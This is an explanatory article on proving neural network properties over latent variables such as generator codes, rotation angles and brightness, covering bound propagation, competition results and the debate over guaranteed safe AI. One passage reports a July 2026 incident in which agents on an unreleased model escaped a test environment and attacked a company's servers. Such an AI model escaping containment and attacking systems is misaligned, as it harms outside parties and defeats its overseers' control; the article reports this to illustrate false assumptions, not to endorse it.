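# Verifying neural networks over meaningful latent variables instead of raw inputs

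## Neural network verification and the limits of pixels and tokens

Neural network verification is the attempt to prove mathematically that a trained neural network behaves correctly on every input in a stated set. Testing checks only the inputs that are run, whereas a proof covers the whole set, even if it is infinite. Researchers took the idea from the formal methods used for conventional software and hardware, and they aim it mostly at systems whose errors can be fatal, such as aircraft collision avoidance, driving and medical diagnosis. Most published proofs concern images and show that small enough changes to a particular image's pixels do not change the network's answer.

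Few users care about that property for its own sake. They want to know whether a face recogniser still works when the head turns, or whether a car still detects the lane in rain. Newer work therefore states properties over latent variables. A latent variable is a quantity from which a program can compute inputs, or the model's outputs, but which is not itself a pixel or a token (the word fragments that language models read). Examples include the angle of a face and a concept inside a language model. A guarantee over latents holds in real use only if the latents cover the inputs that matter, mean what researchers think they mean, and accurately represent what the model computes.

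### What a verifier proves

Treat the network as a function f that turns a list of numbers into another list of numbers. A specification is a statement of the form

for all x in X, f(x) lies in Y,

where X is a set of inputs and Y a set of acceptable outputs. For a traffic-sign classifier, X might hold every image that differs from one photograph of a stop sign by at most 1/255 of the brightness range at each pixel, and Y every output in which "stop sign" has the highest score. In practice, as Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026), in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, explain, verifiers attack the opposite statement and search for an x in X whose output falls outside Y. Such an x is a counterexample, and it refutes the property. If the verifier shows that none exists, the property holds, and the proved statement is a certificate.

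A verifier is sound if every property it proves is true, and complete if, given enough time, it always finds a proof or a counterexample. Many fast verifiers are sound but incomplete, and return "unknown" when their method is too coarse to decide. For networks built from the common ReLU unit, which computes relu(z) = max(0, z), the verification problem is NP-complete, and every known complete method can take exponential time in the worst case.

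Even if a verification algorithm is sound on paper, the software that implements it may have bugs. The field's annual contest, VNN-COMP, gives 10 points for a correct answer and subtracts 150 for a wrong one. Despite this penalty, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that eight of thirteen tools gave at least one answer that was wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. Rounding is a subtler problem, because many proofs assume exact real numbers while the deployed network runs in finite precision.

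### Bounding a very small network

Take a network with two inputs, each between 0 and 1, and the output

y = relu(x1 − x2) + relu(x2 − x1).

The output y equals the distance between x1 and x2, so its true maximum is 1. Suppose the specification requires y ≤ 1.5. The property is true, and the task is to prove it without trying infinitely many inputs.

Bound propagation pushes the whole input set through the network layer by layer and keeps, at each step, a simple set guaranteed to contain every possible value. The simplest choice is an interval. Both x1 − x2 and x2 − x1 lie in [−1, 1]. After the ReLU units, both values lie in [0, 1], and their sum lies in [0, 2]. The upper bound of 2 is correct but loose, and a verifier that stops here must return "unknown". The bound becomes loose at the final addition because intervals do not record that the two differences are opposites, so the calculation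 allows both units to output 1 at once, which no input can cause.

This over-approximation compounds in deep networks. Vorobyov and Ilyushin replaced tighter bounds with intervals at some inner layers of small digit classifiers. This moved the lower bound by 5.6 in a network labelled 256×4 and by 792 in the deeper 256×6. Both bounds remained sound, but the second was too loose to be useful. The textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) says that severe over-approximation causes "stupid mistakes" but judges that the approach works well in practice.

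Linear bounds do better because they are written in terms of the inputs. When z ranges over [−1, 1], relu(z) is at most (z + 1)/2. Adding this bound for the two units gives (x1 − x2 + 1)/2 + (x2 − x1 + 1)/2, where the inputs cancel and leave exactly 1. The CROWN family of verifiers works this way. On larger networks the result is rarely exact, because every ReLU unit whose input might be positive or negative leaves a gap between the linear bound and the true function.

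Branch-and-bound closes such gaps by splitting the problem into pieces and bounding each one. Halving the range of each input in the example gives four squares. Where both inputs lie in [0, 1/2], each difference lies in [−1/2, 1/2], so each unit outputs at most 1/2 and the sum is at most 1. Where x1 lies in the lower half and x2 in the upper, x1 − x2 is never positive, so the first unit outputs 0 and the second at most 1. The other two squares are symmetric to these, so plain interval bounds now prove y ≤ 1.

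Halving the range of each of n inputs gives 2^n boxes, which is too many to check for a 32 by 32 pixel colour image with 3,072 inputs. Verifiers for images therefore usually split on whether the input to a ReLU unit is positive or negative, since the unit is linear on either side. The number of subproblems can still grow exponentially, as Koller, Ladner and Althoff (2025) note in *Out of the Shadows*.

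### Certificates with a probability in them

A certificate can be probabilistic in two senses. A verifier may prove with certainty that a property holds for at least a given fraction of inputs. For example, *Robustness Certification of Generative Models* (Mirman, Gehr and Vechev, 2020) presents a tool that computes guaranteed lower and upper bounds on the fraction of a line of inputs that a classifier labels correctly. A verifier may instead rely on random samples, so that the certificate has a small, stated chance of being false.

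The best-known sampling method is randomized smoothing, which Cohen and colleagues put in its standard form in 2019. It replaces the classifier f with a smoothed classifier g, which adds Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to the input many times, runs f on each noisy copy, and returns the most frequent answer. If the top class has probability at least pA under the noise and every other class at most pB, then g gives the same answer everywhere within Euclidean distance R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB)), where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. With σ = 0.5, pA = 0.9 and pB = 0.1, the radius is about 0.64. The method needs no access to f's internals, so it works on networks of any size, provided there is enough compute to run them thousands of times. But pA and pB are estimated from samples, so the certificate holds only at a chosen confidence level, and it applies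 to g, not f. The radius is also small, since changing a single grey-scale pixel from black to white moves the input a distance of 1 when brightness is on a scale from 0 to 1.

### How large a network verifiers can handle

VNN-COMP provides the best public evidence of the scale at which neural network verification works. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) ranked seven tools, and the 2026 competition had thirteen. The tool α,β-CROWN, which combines linear bounds with branch-and-bound on graphics processors, won both times. In 2026 it settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, proving 1,982 and finding counterexamples for the rest. Vibecheck, which its developers built in two months with Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, finished close behind.

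Results differ greatly between problems, which the totals do not show. The table gives the winner's results on six of the 2026 benchmarks, using figures from Ladner and colleagues.

| Network | Parameters | What varies | Proved | Refuted | Problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | from one pixel to all 150,528 pixel values | 18 | 0 | 18 |
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5–3.8 million | all 3,072 pixel values | 127 | 33 | 200 |
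| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | all 3,072 pixel values, by 1/255 | 123 | 0 | 200 |
| Indoor object classifiers (MetaRoom) | 0.5–7.4 million | pixel ranges from a tiny camera move | 93 | 6 | 100 |
| Sentence classifiers (safeNLP) | 4,000 | 30 numbers that encode a sentence | 418 | 662 | 1,080 |
| Image generator with distance estimator (cGAN) | 0.5–68 million | 5 generator inputs | 8 | 12 | 21 |

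Parameter count alone is a poor guide to difficulty. VGG-16 is by far the largest network here, but some of its properties let only one pixel vary. The vision transformers are about two thousand times smaller, have two or three layers, and correctly label only about 60% of unaltered test images, yet the winning tool left 77 of their 200 problems unresolved. Another tool, ACT, returned "proved" on all 200. This result deserves some caution because the benchmark's designers had removed most images with known counterexamples, so few cases remain that could expose a false proof.

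Verification is further off for language models. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) bounds how the attention of GPT-2 small, a model with 124 million parameters, shifts under small perturbations. The bounds are fully analytical for the first layer, but for deeper layers and for the model end to end they rely on an error term estimated from samples and multiplied by a safety factor. A search for counterexamples across 450 cases found none, which is good evidence but not a proof. The largest language models now in use have thousands of times as many parameters as GPT-2 small.

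### What a ball of small pixel changes leaves out

The usual input set for images is a norm ball, which contains all images in which no pixel differs from the original by more than ε. It became standard because it is easy to write down and captures adversarial examples, where changes too faint for a person to see still flip a classifier's answer. However, it poorly describes how images vary in the world.

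An image with brightness values from 0 to 1 might show a black vertical line, one pixel wide, on a white page. If the line moves one pixel to the right, a person would barely notice, but two columns of pixels change from one extreme to the other. Only a ball with ε = 1 contains the new image, and that ball contains every possible image. A slight rotation has the same effect along every sharp edge. Brightening a scene by a fifth of the range needs a smaller ε of 0.2, or 51/255, but the certificates in the competition typically use an ε between 1/255 and 8/255.

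Enlarging the ball does not solve the problem, because the specifications eventually conflict. Every image lies within 1/2 of uniform grey, so at ε = 1/2 the balls around a photograph of a cat and a photograph of a dog both contain the same grey picture. No classifier can satisfy both specifications, since it would have to give that picture two labels. Requiring robustness lowers accuracy well before that point. Ladner and colleagues report on CIFAR-10 classifiers trained to be easy to certify. At ε = 2/255, one such network labels 84% of test images correctly and has certificates for 66%. Its counterpart at ε = 8/255, about 3% of the brightness range, labels 57% correctly and has certificates for 35%.

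Other shapes have a related problem. Most verifiers represent sets of values as convex shapes, which contain the straight line between any two of their points. Mirman and colleagues consider a photograph of a head turned to one side and its mirror image. Any convex set that contains both images also contains their pixel-by-pixel average, which looks like a double exposure rather than a head. The real views between the two follow a curved path through the space of images as the head turns, and a convex set large enough to contain that path also contains many unrealistic images. A classifier may well fail on some of these, and the proof then fails even though the classifier handles every real view correctly.

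The MetaRoom benchmark shows how little real camera movement a box of pixel ranges can cover. Its designers moved a simulated camera through a scanned room, recorded the lowest and highest value of each pixel along the way, and used verifiers to try to prove the label for every image within those ranges. A single number describes the camera's position, but the box lets 5,376 pixel values vary independently. The example movements that Ladner and colleagues give are a hundredth of a millimetre and a four-thousandth of a degree. The 93 proofs in the table are valid, but they cover movements too small for any robot to keep its camera within.

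### Why tokens are harder

Pixels at least have a natural distance, since brightness 0.50 is close to 0.51. Tokens have no such distance because their numbers in a language model's vocabulary are arbitrary labels. Counting changed tokens does not measure change of meaning either. "The valve is now open" and "the valve is not open" differ by one word and contradict each other, while "someone has opened the valve" shares few words with the first sentence and means nearly the same.

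Verifiers get around this by using embeddings, the vectors that a language model first turns tokens into, because embeddings have distances between them. According to Zhang and colleagues, the standard input set for verifying transformers, the architecture behind current language models, is a ball around the embeddings of one text. Their own balls reached 3–7% of the way to the nearest swap of one token for another, so they contained no other text. The certificate therefore covers the original text and nearby vectors that no text produces. Rewordings that add or drop a word always fall outside the ball because they change the number of vectors.

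The safeNLP benchmark builds its sets from real rewordings. Its designers altered each sentence by character, by word and as a whole, computed a vector for each version with a sentence-embedding model, and drew the smallest box around those vectors. This comes closer to meaning, but only the small classifier that takes the vectors as input is verified. The box also contains points that correspond to no sentence, so a counterexample may not match any text a person could type.

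### Variables that carry meaning

Alternatively, the verifier can range over the quantity of interest. If z is a latent variable and g turns it into an input, the specification is that f(g(z)) lies in Y for all z in Z. The verifier treats g and f as one long network, whose input set can be a simple interval even though the images g produces from it form a complicated curve.

In the simplest case, z is a parameter of a known transformation, such as a rotation angle or a change in brightness, and g is an explicit formula that applies the transformation to a given picture.

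For changes that nobody can write as a formula, z can be fed to a generator (also called a decoder), a network that turns latent variables into inputs such as images. An encoder does the reverse and compresses an image into a short list of numbers. Mirman and colleagues encode a face and its mirror image, draw a straight line between the two codes, and use the generator to turn points on the line into views of the head at angles in between. They then ask whether a baldness classifier gives the same output along the whole line.

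The latent variable can also be inside the model under study, as an activation, which is the vector of numbers that a network computes at an inner layer for a given input. A specification can then use a set of activations instead of a set of inputs and concern only the layers that follow. Single entries of an activation seldom have a clear meaning, so researchers look for features, which are directions or units in activation space that they take to represent one human-readable concept each. They often find features with a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a network that learns to approximate an activation as a sum of a few features from a large learned dictionary. This sum always leaves out some of the activation.

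The coordinates of a "latent space" are not always meaningful. Koller and colleagues use the term for auxiliary coordinates that arise from how their verifier represents sets, and these do not correspond to anything a person would recognise.

Working over latents also makes branch-and-bound on the inputs practical again, because the verifier has far fewer ranges to split. The cGAN benchmark has five, while VGG-16 has 150,528 inputs. But the generator g becomes part of the theorem. The proof covers the images that g produces from Z, so it applies to a real camera only to the extent that those images include the real ones, a condition known as coverage.

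## What a guarantee over latent variables says about real inputs

A verifier that works over latent variables proves that

for all z in Z, f(g(z)) lies in Y,

where f is the network under study and g the generator. The user wants to know something else:

for all x in R, f(x) lies in Y,

where R is the set of real inputs of interest, for instance every image that a car's camera will record in rain. Four premises connect the two statements:

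1. The verifier is sound.
2. The generated images cover the real ones, so that every x in R equals g(z) for some z in Z.
3. The coordinates of z mean what the specification says they mean.
4. If the verifier worked on features, or on some other simplified description in place of the model, that description is faithful to what the model computes.

Coverage means that every real input x equals g(z) for some z, so f(x) = f(g(z)) must be in Y if the certificate is sound. Meaning matters whenever the specification mentions a quantity such as an angle or a distance, and faithfulness matters whenever the verifier is given something other than the model itself.

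The inference fails if any of its premises is missing. An unsound verifier may "prove" a false statement, and the competition results show that this is a practical concern.

Meaning is a separate premise from coverage, because a generator can produce every real image and still mislabel them. Suppose that f estimates the distance to the car ahead from an image, and that the specification requires f(g(z)) to be within half a metre of z. Suppose also that g covers every real image, but g(z) is the picture a real camera takes at z + 2 metres. If f outputs exactly z for every g(z), the verifier proves that the error is zero. Yet the real image at 10 metres is g(8), so f outputs 8, and its estimate is 2 metres too short on every real image. This can happen when f and g are trained on the same mislabelled data.

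A guarantee over latent variables can fail on real inputs if those variables don't faithfully capture the model's activations. Suppose a model's margin (the score of the correct class minus the highest other score) is a − 3r, where a is the strength of a feature and r measures the part of the activation that a sparse autoencoder leaves out. A verifier that includes only the feature treats r as 0, so it proves a margin of at least 0.2 whenever a ≥ 0.2. But a real input with a = 0.2 and r = 0.1 has a margin of −0.1, so the model misclassifies it.

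Only soundness is purely a matter of mathematics and software. Kang and Kim (2026) point out in *Safety Is $\Pi_1$, Provability Is $\Sigma_1$* that a machine can check that a conclusion follows from recorded data and definitions, but whether those data and definitions represent the world correctly is "a question of another kind". In their account, a proof of safety moves the remaining risk elsewhere without removing it.

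### A counterexample and its repair

A failure of coverage is easy to miss because nothing in the verifier's output reveals it. Take images with two pixels, x1 and x2, each between 0 and 1. In the training photographs the two pixels are always equal, so the generator learns g(z) = (z, z) for z in [0, 1]. Let the classifier's margin be

0.2 − 4|x1 − x2|.

The term |x1 − x2| is the output of the small ReLU network in the previous section, so verifiers handle this classifier easily. Every generated image has equal pixels and therefore a margin of 0.2, so the certificate is exact. But the real image (0.5, 0.6) has margin 0.2 − 0.4 = −0.2, and the classifier mislabels it. Neither a tighter verifier nor more values of z would help, because g cannot produce this image.

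The fix is to enlarge the set by an error allowance. If the verifier considers every image with |x1 − x2| ≤ d, the smallest margin is 0.2 − 4d, so the enlarged certificate covers only differences below 0.05. If the allowance instead bounds the error at each pixel, the limit is 0.025 per pixel, because the two errors can have opposite signs. In general, if the margin is at least m on the generated images and changes by at most L per unit of distance, and every real input lies within distance δ of a generated one, then the margin on real inputs is at least m − Lδ.

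Approximate coverage is therefore enough if the classifier has margin to spare. No allowance can extend the guarantee to (0.5, 0.6), because the classifier fails there.

Because the allowance is a norm ball around each generated image, it may have to be very large to cover errors that a person would barely notice. For example, if a generator draws a lane marking one pixel to the left of its true place, the pixel distance may be close to the maximum. The enlarged set may also include unrealistic images on which the classifier fails, which makes the proof fail. *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* (2025) traces a similar difficulty to the design of generators, whose latent variables encourage diverse output, while verification needs tight and physically grounded sets of images. A set that is too small makes the inference invalid, whereas one that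 is too large leaves it valid but can make a true property unprovable.

### Learned perturbation sets

The two-pixel generator is wrong because its training data never varied in one direction. Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Learning perturbation sets for robust machine learning*, try to learn the right variations from pairs of images, each made up of a picture x and an altered version x̃ with, say, added fog or different lighting. Their generator takes x and a latent vector z, and the learned set is

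S(x) = {g(z, x) : ‖z‖ ≤ ε}.

They propose two conditions for such a set. The "necessary subset" condition requires S(x) to contain an image within distance δ of x̃. This is approximate coverage of one pair, and a worst-case guarantee needs it. The "sufficient likelihood" condition requires the generator to give x̃ at least a stated probability density, on average over random z, which is useful for producing extra training data.

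Wong and Kolter prove that a conditional variational autoencoder can meet both conditions. It consists of an encoder and a generator trained together. The encoder maps a pair (x, x̃) to a distribution over codes, and the generator reconstructs x̃ from a code and x. Training keeps the encoder's distribution close to a normal distribution that depends only on x. The proof for the subset condition has three steps.

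1. Assume that the average squared reconstruction error over the cloud is at most D.
2. Take a ball that holds a share 1 − α of the cloud's probability. Some code in the ball must have squared error of at most D/(1 − α), since otherwise the ball alone would push the average above D.
3. Because the cloud is close to the normal distribution, the ball lies within a computable radius ε of that distribution's centre, and S(x) therefore includes the image that this code produces.

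With α = 0.1, the learned set contains an image whose squared error is at most about 11% above D.

The first step is the weak point, because the theorem converts a low training loss on a pair into approximate coverage of that pair but does not apply to pairs whose loss nobody has measured. Wong and Kolter therefore measure the error on test images and report averages of 0.005 for twelve corruptions of CIFAR-10 photographs and 0.006 for changes in lighting. These averages can be low even if the set misses a few images badly. Even the typical error may be too large for the repair above. If 0.005 is a mean squared error on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, the typical pixel is off by about 0.07, or 18/255. That is more than twice 8/255, the largest allowance that competition certificates typically use.

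The guarantee also covers only latent codes within the chosen radius ε. Wong and Kolter test their CIFAR-10 classifiers at radii of 2.7, 3.9 and 10.2, the 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles of the encoder's codes, so even the largest radius excludes a quarter of the codes. The learned set still works well for training. At radius 3.9, a classifier trained against worst-case corruptions from the set withstood an attack on 66% of test images, compared with 18% after standard training. These figures come from searching for failures, so they are test results rather than proofs.

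*Rethinking Generative Mode Coverage* (2019) offers a different kind of guarantee, with an algorithm that combines several generators into a mixture and puts a lower bound on how well the mixture covers every data point. The bound holds provided that each generator approximates its target distribution well enough, so this guarantee also depends on how well training succeeded.

### Robustness with probability 1 − δ under a generator

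A specification can also give up on covering everything and ask for a high probability. Fijalkow and Gupta (2019), in *Verification of Neural Networks*, start from the goal that a classifier should label every real image of a category correctly, even after a perturbation. To make this precise they train a generator G for each category c, which turns random noise z into images. A classifier C is (ε, δ)-robust if, for every category,

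P( C(G(z′)) = c for all z′ with ‖z − z′‖ ≤ ε ) ≥ 1 − δ,

where z is drawn from a normal distribution. In words, a random generated image and all its close neighbours in latent space get the right label with probability at least 1 − δ. To check this, one draws many values of z, runs an ordinary verifier around each, and counts the successes. Ten thousand draws estimate the probability to within about one percentage point.

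In 2019 this was too slow at scale. Each local check took from dozens of seconds to a few minutes, so 10,000 checks for a single category would have taken a week at one minute each. Fijalkow and Gupta instead measured the simpler case with ε = 0 and searched for failures.

The definition assumes that the generator produces a wide variety of images, that almost all of them are realistic, and that nearby noise gives similar images. Fijalkow and Gupta tested realism by showing 100 generated digits to five people, who identified 96 correctly. The other four were rubbish or misread. Variety matters more than realism for the inference to real inputs, because an unrealistic image can only make the requirement stricter. For variety, which is the coverage premise, they cite the success of generators in general.

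Fijalkow and Gupta's results show how much the score depends on the generator. A small digit classifier scored 99.8% on the standard test set, 98.9% on images from a generator trained on the standard data, and 92.8% on images from a generator whose training data also included rotated, sheared and shifted digits. They argue that the dependence is small, because two generators trained on separate halves of one dataset gave nearly the same scores. But both halves lack the same kinds of images, so this comparison can't show how those omissions affect the score.

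The step from the generator's probabilities to real ones remains unproved. If the probabilities that the two distributions give to any set of images differ by at most τ, the failure rate on real images is at most δ + τ. Fijalkow and Gupta give no estimate of τ. In the two-pixel example, δ is 0, but if no real image has exactly equal pixels, τ is 1 and the classifier may fail on every real image.

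In *Metrics and Methods for Robustness Evaluation of Neural Networks with Generative Models*, Buzhinsky, Nerinovsky and Tripakis (2020) explicitly make the same assumption, that a well-trained generator samples from the real distribution. They also evaluate classifiers on reconstructions, made by encoding real images and then decoding them. Because each reconstruction starts from a real image, comparing the two shows what the generator loses.

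### Can held-out data bound the uncovered share?

Nobody can define R mathematically for a camera in the open world. *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time* (2024) notes that no established method exists for mathematically modelling the range of real images a system might encounter. But R can be sampled, and a sample bounds how much of R the generator misses.

To bound the share of real inputs that the enlarged set leaves uncovered, we can take n real inputs that were not used to train the generator and, for each one, search for a z in Z that brings g(z) within δ of it. If the search succeeds, the input is covered. If it fails, the input may still be covered, but counting it as a miss can only overestimate the uncovered share. If that share were u, the chance of no misses would be (1 − u)^n, which falls below 5% once u exceeds roughly 3/n. With no misses in 1,000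 inputs, we can therefore be 95% confident that the uncovered share is below about 0.3%. Ten misses in 1,000 raise the bound to about 1.7%. If a verifier has also proved the property on the enlarged set, the classifier is right on all but the uncovered share of real inputs.

The same 1,000 inputs could also test the classifier directly. If it labelled all of them correctly, the same arithmetic would bound its error rate at 0.3% without any proof. The latent certificate still has advantages over this test. The coverage measurement doesn't depend on the classifier, so engineers can reuse it for each new version. The guarantee also holds for every input in the covered region, including rare ones and those an adversary picks, whereas the test bounds only the average error rate.

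Neither benefit extends to the uncovered inputs, where an adversary would naturally look for failures. The bound also applies only while new inputs come from the same distribution as the sample. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) notes that a million miles of driving without intervention is evidence of a low failure rate, but that this evidence may no longer apply if other drivers become more aggressive around autonomous cars.

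Held-out data can also test whether a latent variable means what it is supposed to mean, if someone has recorded its true value for each image. *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) compares held-out camera frames with the images its generator produces for the same physical state. This comparison would reveal the error in the generator whose distances are off by 2 metres, which a search over all z would miss.

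### The dispute over guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple and 16 co-authors apply the same structure to AI systems in general. A guaranteed safe AI system, in their terms, has three components. A world model describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect its surroundings, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier provides a quantitative guarantee that the system meets the specification relative to the world model. The generator g is a small world model in this sense. Their definition itself requires the world model to cover all future effects that bear on the specification and, where feasible, to err on the side of including too much.

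"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" ranks world models from level 0, where there is no world model, to level 5, where the specification holds in all possible worlds. Level 1 is a trained black-box simulator, and a learned image generator belongs roughly there. Level 3 requires causal models that human experts have fully audited, and level 4 requires formal proof that the model is a sound abstraction of physical laws.

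Critics have focused their objections on the world model. Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, argues that proofs apply to systems of symbols and that nobody has the models or the data to represent the relevant parts of the world in such a system. In one of his examples, engineers formally verified properties of the onboard software for the lander that took the Perseverance rover to Mars, but software accounts for only about a fifth of the risk in such missions, and no proof covered the landing itself. For biological threats, he notes that a leading simulation in 2022 modelled one very simple cell for 20 minutes of simulated time, while a human body has some 36 trillion cells. Hatfield-Dodds, in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, objects that the approach moves the problem without solving it, since someone must still show that the world model matches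 the world. He would rather spend the effort analysing threats directly.

Dalrymple and colleagues answer that every safety strategy relies on beliefs about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. This fairly rebuts the charge that their approach is uniquely fragile, but it does not make the beliefs true. They also argue that an AI able to carry out dangerous plans reliably would show that sufficiently accurate models are possible. That argument is weaker, because an attacker needs only one plan that works, while a safety proof must cover every plan. Kang and Kim's paper depends on the same difference between finding one example and ruling out all of them. The AI's knowledge may also take a form that no person can audit and no verifier can use.

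*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* gives a better reply, arguing that a world model need not be exact. For example, a model can correctly predict that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees without predicting the temperature itself. The true behaviour only has to be among the possibilities the model allows, just as the error allowance in the two-pixel example had to cover the true error. The model therefore doesn't have to simulate every cell. However, a set of possibilities wide enough to include the true behaviour may also include some that violate the safety property. Whether it does will depend on the system.

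Small errors in the world model also add up over time. Dalrymple and colleagues calculate that if the model is wrong with probability at most ε per step, a policy that is safe in the model is safe in reality for n steps with probability at least (1 − ε)^n. Testing about 3,000 held-out inputs without an error supports an ε of 0.001. Over 1,000 steps, or 50 seconds for a controller issuing 20 commands a second, this guarantees safety with a probability of only 37%. Reaching 99% would take an ε of about 0.00001 and about 300,000 inputs tested without an error, which would also have to resemble the situations that the controller itself brings about. Yu (2026), in *Towards Safe World Models*, a survey of 163 works, warns that predictive accuracy alone does not establish safety, because errors can propagate into unsafe decisions and persist through later updates. However, *Foundation World Models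 for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) cites recent methods that learn world models with a measurable abstraction error, so the allowance for error need not be a guess.

The defenders' other proposal is a run-time monitor, which compares incoming data with the model's predictions and switches to a cautious backup when they diverge. For image generators this is an improvement, because coverage no longer has to be assumed in advance. When an image x arrives, the monitor searches for a z in Z with g(z) close enough to x. If it finds one, the enlarged certificate applies to x, whatever the other real inputs look like. In the two-pixel example, the monitor would accept (0.50, 0.54) and reject (0.5, 0.6). The scheme needs a fast search, a safe backup, and a generator accurate enough that the monitor does not reject most real images. Current generators may not be that accurate.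 The monitor also does not check whether the latent variables have the meanings assigned to them, so a mislabelled generator would still pass on every image.

Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) make the critics' case in *Reality Is the Final Verifier*. They argue that a sound proof can establish that a program meets its requirements in every situation a model of the environment allows, but not that the model includes everything important. Adding detail produces a larger model with the same problem. They conclude that in an open and changing world, engineers can reduce the mismatch between the model and the world but cannot certify that they have eliminated it. They allow exceptions where every possible case can be listed. An 8-bit adder has 65,536 possible pairs of inputs, so a proof about its arithmetic can cover them all, though it would not cover the chip's timing or its behaviour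 when hot.

One of their examples is the breach of July 2026, in which agents running on an unreleased OpenAI model escaped a test environment and attacked servers at the AI company Hugging Face. The evaluators had wrongly assumed that the environment was isolated. OpenAI had tested the environment but had not proved it secure, so the case illustrates a false assumption about the world rather than a failed proof.

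Safeguarded AI, the main public programme on the guaranteed-safe agenda, has since changed course. ARIA, a British research funding agency, started it in 2024 under Dalrymple's direction. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that he had cancelled the plan to fund specialised machine-learning systems because he now expected general frontier models to acquire the necessary abilities anyway. The programme's revised thesis, set out by Ammann in *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), moves £18 million into tools for modelling and proof and makes cybersecurity the first application. The stated reasons are urgency and the potential for rapid progress, but software is also a field where a model can match what it describes unusually closely. The formally verified seL4 microkernel, the core of an operating system, withstood sustained attacks by testers on real systems,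 including a helicopter.

Ammann expects that as AI makes proofs easier to produce, trust will come to depend on the specifications and the assumptions around them. The programme therefore also funds ways for people to audit those assumptions and ways to check at run time whether observations still fit the model.

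## Changes of meaning given by an explicit rule, in images and in text

A change described by its meaning, such as a rotation or a synonym, is usually called a semantic perturbation. When a rule produces every altered input that the specification mentions, coverage is no longer in doubt. For example, if the property concerns one photograph rotated by any angle up to 10 degrees, a program can compute each rotated version, so the generated images are exactly the images of interest. Likewise, a list of synonyms determines which rewordings of a sentence count. The remaining problem is mathematical, apart from the question of whether the rule matches the changes that happen in the world.

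### Brightness as a single input

Many changes to an image can be written as small neural networks. *Towards Verifying Robustness of Neural Networks Against A Family of Semantic Perturbations* (Mohapatra, Weng and colleagues, 2019) uses this to build Semantify-NN, which places an extra layer in front of the classifier. The layer's only input is the strength of the change, and the original image becomes part of its fixed weights.

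For brightness and contrast, the layer replaces each pixel value x with

min(max((1 + c)x + b, 0), 1),

where b shifts the brightness, c scales the contrast, and the outer functions keep the result between black and white. If u stands for (1 + c)x + b, this equals relu(u) − relu(u − 1), so two ReLU units per pixel reproduce the change exactly. For example, a pixel at 0.9 with b = 0.2 and c = 0 has u = 1.1, and the layer outputs 1.1 − 0.1 = 1.

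A classifier with two pixels shows how the layer helps. Let x1 = 0.3 and x2 = 0.6, let the margin be x2 − x1 − 0.1, and let b, which is added to both pixels, range from −0.2 to 0.2. A box of pixel ranges allows x1 = 0.5 and x2 = 0.4 together, which gives a margin of −0.2, so the proof fails. With the layer, both pixels depend on the same b, and the margin is (0.6 + b) − (0.3 + b) − 0.1 = 0.2 throughout. The classifier actually fails at b = 0.6, well beyond this range, because above b = 0.4 the brighter pixel saturates at 1 and the margin shrinks to 0.6 − b.

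The difference was about as large on real networks. Mohapatra and colleagues certified one CIFAR-10 classifier against changes in lightness, on a scale from 0 to 1. A plain box of pixel ranges gave an average certified change of 0.0004. The layer raised this to 0.047, and splitting the range into pieces raised it to 0.244. A grid search found failures at 0.263 on average, which left little room for improvement. These 2019 figures are somewhat flattering because they cover only one randomly chosen wrong class per image, and the certified change against all wrong classes could be smaller.

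Some changes need no verifier because they have only finitely many cases, such as shifting an image by a whole number of pixels or hiding part of it with a square patch. Mohapatra and colleagues ran the classifier on every case, which took less than 1.4 seconds per image. Angles cannot be checked this way, because a classifier that is right at 30° and at 30.00009° might still fail somewhere in between.

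### Why rotation is harder

A rotated image has to fit the same pixel grid as the original. To compute an output pixel, a program rotates its position back by the angle, to a point between four pixels of the original, and blends their values according to distance. As the angle grows, this point moves along an arc over light and dark areas, so the output pixel may brighten and darken several times. Each original pixel affects the output pixel only within a narrow range of angles.

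Straight lines fit such a curve badly. Without splitting the range of angles, Semantify-NN certified an average rotation of 0.006° for one CIFAR-10 classifier, and Mohapatra and colleagues found that good results would take about 40,000 pieces. They reduced the computation by using one set of linear bounds for each group of 100 neighbouring pieces. This raised the average to 14.8°, while a grid search found failures at 37.5°. On MNIST, a set of small pictures of handwritten digits, the corresponding figures for one network were 46.2° and 51.4°.

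*Certifying Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks* (Balunović, Baader and colleagues, 2019) presents DeepG, a tool that treats the whole calculation from angle to pixel value as one function and encloses it between two straight lines. This avoids bounding the sines, products and blends one by one, which would add some error with each bound. The paper's example follows one pixel of a digit as the angle φ goes from 0 to π/4 radians (45°).

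DeepG first samples the pixel's value at several angles. At 0.1, 0.2, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.7 radians, the values are 0.98, 0.97, 0.92, 0.79 and 0.44. A linear program then finds 1.07 − 0.90φ, the line that fits most closely without going above any of these five points. This line is not yet a valid lower bound, because at φ = 0 it is 1.07, which is above the maximum pixel value.

DeepG next bounds how far the line can rise above the true curve at angles it did not sample. It uses a Lipschitz constant L, which limits how fast this excess can change. If the line exceeds the curve by v at the midpoint of an interval of width w, the excess anywhere in the interval is at most v + Lw/2. DeepG keeps splitting the interval with the highest upper bound until the bounds are close to values it has observed. In the example, it finds an excess of 0.08, with a tolerance of 0.02. Lowering the line by 0.10 gives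 0.97 − 0.90φ, which is a sound lower bound at every angle. An interval bound could not exceed 0.44 anywhere in the range, whereas this line starts at 0.97.

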